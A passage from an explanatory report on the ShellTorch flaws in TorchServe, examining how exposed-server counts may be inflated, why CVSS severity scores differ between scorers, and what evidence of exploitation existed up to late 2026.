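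In October, Oligo said many of the addresses belonged to Fortune 500 companies. The later write-up also lists Fortune 100 companies and national governments among the owners. Oligo named none of them and did not say how it had matched addresses to owners. Public records show who holds a block of addresses, and for a rented machine that is usually the cloud provider. Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company are all in the Fortune 100. If Oligo relied on such records, it could have counted a start-up's server on a rented Amazon machine as a Fortune 100 server.

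### From exposed addresses to servers at risk

The error message does not show the server's version or its allowed_urls setting. The version mattered less in October 2023, because even version 0.8.2 left the handler route open unless the operator had changed allowed_urls. Operators who had left the management API open had probably not changed that setting either. Oligo could therefore reasonably assume that most servers with an open management API were vulnerable, although it could not know this about any particular server without testing it.

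Duplicates and decoys are harder to allow for. Nobody has published the real proportions, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a scan gets the reply from ten addresses. Three of them lead to the same machine, so there are eight machines. Two of those are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to record attacks. Another two fetch archives only from their owners' storage, so a stranger can delete their models but cannot run code. Of the remaining four, one is a student's forgotten test of the kitten classifier. An attacker could use it to run other programs, but it holds no valuable model to steal. That leaves three servers where an attack could do the kind of damage Oligo described.

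An internet scan also misses some vulnerable servers. If a company opens the management API only to its internal network, Censys cannot detect it, but an intruder already inside the network can use it.

### Counts by other organisations

Other organisations repeated Oligo's figures. *ShellTorch flaws expose AI servers to code execution attacks*, from Hong Kong's computer emergency team (HKCERT), gives "tens of thousands", while The Record's *AWS warns of ‘ShellTorch’ issue affecting code related to AI models* quotes Oligo's "thousands". SecurityWeek wrote more cautiously that tens of thousands of instances "could be vulnerable".

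No organisation other than Oligo appears to have published a count of exposed TorchServe servers between October 2023 and late 2026. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Censys counted about 183,000 addresses running AI services in October 2025 and over 294,000 by early 2026. These counts cover AI services of every kind, so they cannot be used to check Oligo's estimate.

Research on Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machine, shows that counts of exposed servers can be misleading. Censys' *Ollama Drama* found that more than half of the hosts with an open Ollama server were in a single Amazon network. They might have been real users' machines, but some offered so many unrelated services that Censys suspected honeypots. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) points out that results from a third party's index depend on how often the index is updated and inherit biases that outsiders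 cannot audit. Oligo's Censys search has both weaknesses. The same study cautions against applying its Ollama results to other model servers, which differ in their binding addresses, authentication and deployment methods.

A new count of TorchServe servers would need a better test than Oligo's. Since version 0.11.1, TorchServe has blocked model registration at runtime by default, and PyTorch shows the refusal as code 405 with the same message Oligo searched for. Repeating Oligo's search could therefore wrongly count servers that block registration as ones that allow it.

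The example in the documentation dates from 30 May 2024, seven weeks before the release of 0.11.1, and its request includes no access token. If the released version checks tokens first, someone without a token may get a different error from the one in the example. But some operators have turned tokens off and left registration off, so their servers could still match the search. EIP, a site that tracks public exploits, still lists the example's error message as a search term, along with a template for Nuclei, a public scanning tool.

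### Why the severity scores differ

Those who scored the two flaws agreed on most CVSS criteria but differed on what access the attacker needs beforehand and on whether the damage spreads beyond TorchServe, which CVSS calls a change of "scope".

GitHub, which issued the identifier for the SSRF flaw, scored the flaw 10.0, according to MITRE's *TorchServe Server-Side Request Forgery* (2023). The entry in GCVE (2023), an open vulnerability database, also shows NIST's score of 9.8, which Oligo used. The maintainers' advisory on OSV gives the deserialization flaw a score of 9.9.

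| Flaw | Scored by | Access needed beforehand | Damage spreads beyond TorchServe | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSRF | GitHub | None | Yes | 10.0 |
| SSRF | NIST | None | No | 9.8 |
| Deserialization | Maintainers' advisory | Low privileges | Yes | 9.9 |

CVSS combines a number for how easy an attack is with another for how much damage it does. NIST's numbers for the SSRF flaw are 3.9 and 5.9, which add up to 9.8. If the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable software, the damage number rises to 6.0 and the formula multiplies the sum by 1.08, giving 10.7, which CVSS caps at 10. GitHub and NIST therefore disagreed only about whether the damage extends beyond TorchServe. An attacker's code starts with TorchServe's permissions, but it may reach other programs, files and cloud accounts from there.

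The maintainers titled their deserialization advisory "Pre-Auth Remote Code Execution", meaning an attacker does not need to log in. Yet their severity score assumes the attacker has low privileges, such as an ordinary user's account, which lowers the exploitability subscore from 3.9 to 3.1 and the overall score from 10.0 to 9.9. The title is more accurate for a server with an open management API, because TorchServe had no accounts or passwords in 2023.

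SecurityWeek reported a larger difference over the SSRF flaw. Oligo called it "critical" (9.0 and above), while PyTorch's developers called it "high" (7.0 to 8.9). SecurityWeek gave no reason for the developers' choice, but the lower label would fit a server configured as the documentation described, with the management API listening only on 127.0.0.1. Under this setup, which is TorchServe's built-in default, an attacker must already have some way to act on the machine. That lowers the ease number to 2.5 and would lower NIST's score to 8.4. The flaw is "critical" when the supplied Docker image opens port 8081 to the internet.

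Tenable's *PyTorch TorchServe SSRF (CVE-2023-43654)* (2023), a page for users of its security scanner, lowers the flaw's CVSS score from 9.8 to 8.8 by assuming that attackers have only demonstration code and that an official fix exists. CVSS multiplies the score by 0.94 for the first assumption and 0.95 for the second. The reduction for a fix is too large, since version 0.8.2 only added a warning about this flaw. Without that reduction, the score would be 9.3.

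Sources other than Oligo support calling these flaws critical on an exposed server. GitHub scored the SSRF flaw higher than Oligo did. TorchServe's maintainers, Amazon and Meta, rated the deserialization flaw 9.9 in their own advisory, even though they had an interest in making the flaws look smaller or already dealt with. Meta's spokesperson described TorchServe to SecurityWeek as "an optional tool for PyTorch". SecurityWeek added Meta's statement to its article and reworded the last paragraph to say that version 0.8.2 "patches all vulnerabilities", but that release had not patched them all.

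### Attack tools and recorded attacks

Rapid7 dates its Metasploit module for attacking TorchServe to 12 October 2023, nine days after Oligo's announcement, and announced it the next day (Rapid7, 2023). The module automates the settings-file route, so an attacker no longer had to work out the steps. Oligo had not yet published its technical details, but TorchServe's code was public.

EIP counts three public exploits for the SSRF flaw but classes only one, the Metasploit module, as a working attack. The other two are Oligo's own projects for checking and demonstrating the flaw. EIP describes one of these as a scanner and could not establish what the other did.

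None of the companies involved knew of any attacks in October 2023, and no public sign of one appeared for two years. In September 2024 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, assessed the SSRF flaw for MITRE's record. It judged that attackers could automate the attack and gain total control, but marked exploitation as "poc" (proof of concept), meaning that working code was public and CISA knew of no active attacks.

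The first recorded attempts to exploit the SSRF flaw date from 26 November 2025. According to EIP, the security firm VulnCheck added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities that day. GCVE gives the same date for the first sighting by the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that runs honeypots. Because the dates match, both entries may rest on the same observation.

GCVE's entry marks the flaw as "exploited", but the evidence from Shadowserver, with a stated confidence of 70%, consists of attempts against honeypots (decoy servers). Someone sent these honeypots requests resembling the attack, but the sender could have been a criminal, a researcher or a company scanning for vulnerable servers. The attempts don't show that anyone took over a working server.

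The attempts also appear to be few. Shadowserver's honeypots recorded 48 connections for the TorchServe flaw on 20 October 2026. Three days later they recorded 3,976 for a flaw in Mirth Connect, a program that exchanges medical data, according to GCVE. Criminals have used the Mirth Connect flaw in ransomware attacks, and CISA lists it in its own catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. As of 20 October 2026, CISA had not added the TorchServe flaw.

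Predictions of future attacks vary widely. EPSS, a statistical model, estimates the chance that someone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Its estimate for the TorchServe flaw was 91% earlier in 2026 and 42% on 20 October, which was still higher than for almost 99% of scored vulnerabilities. Tenable's priority rating, which also reflects the threat from attackers, was only 4.9 out of 10, or "medium", on a page last updated in March 2026. Both numbers are of little use to an operator with an exposed server, because neither takes that server's settings into account.

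No organisation appears to have publicly reported a break-in through ShellTorch by late 2026. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because copying a model leaves the original in place, and the company may never notice the theft.
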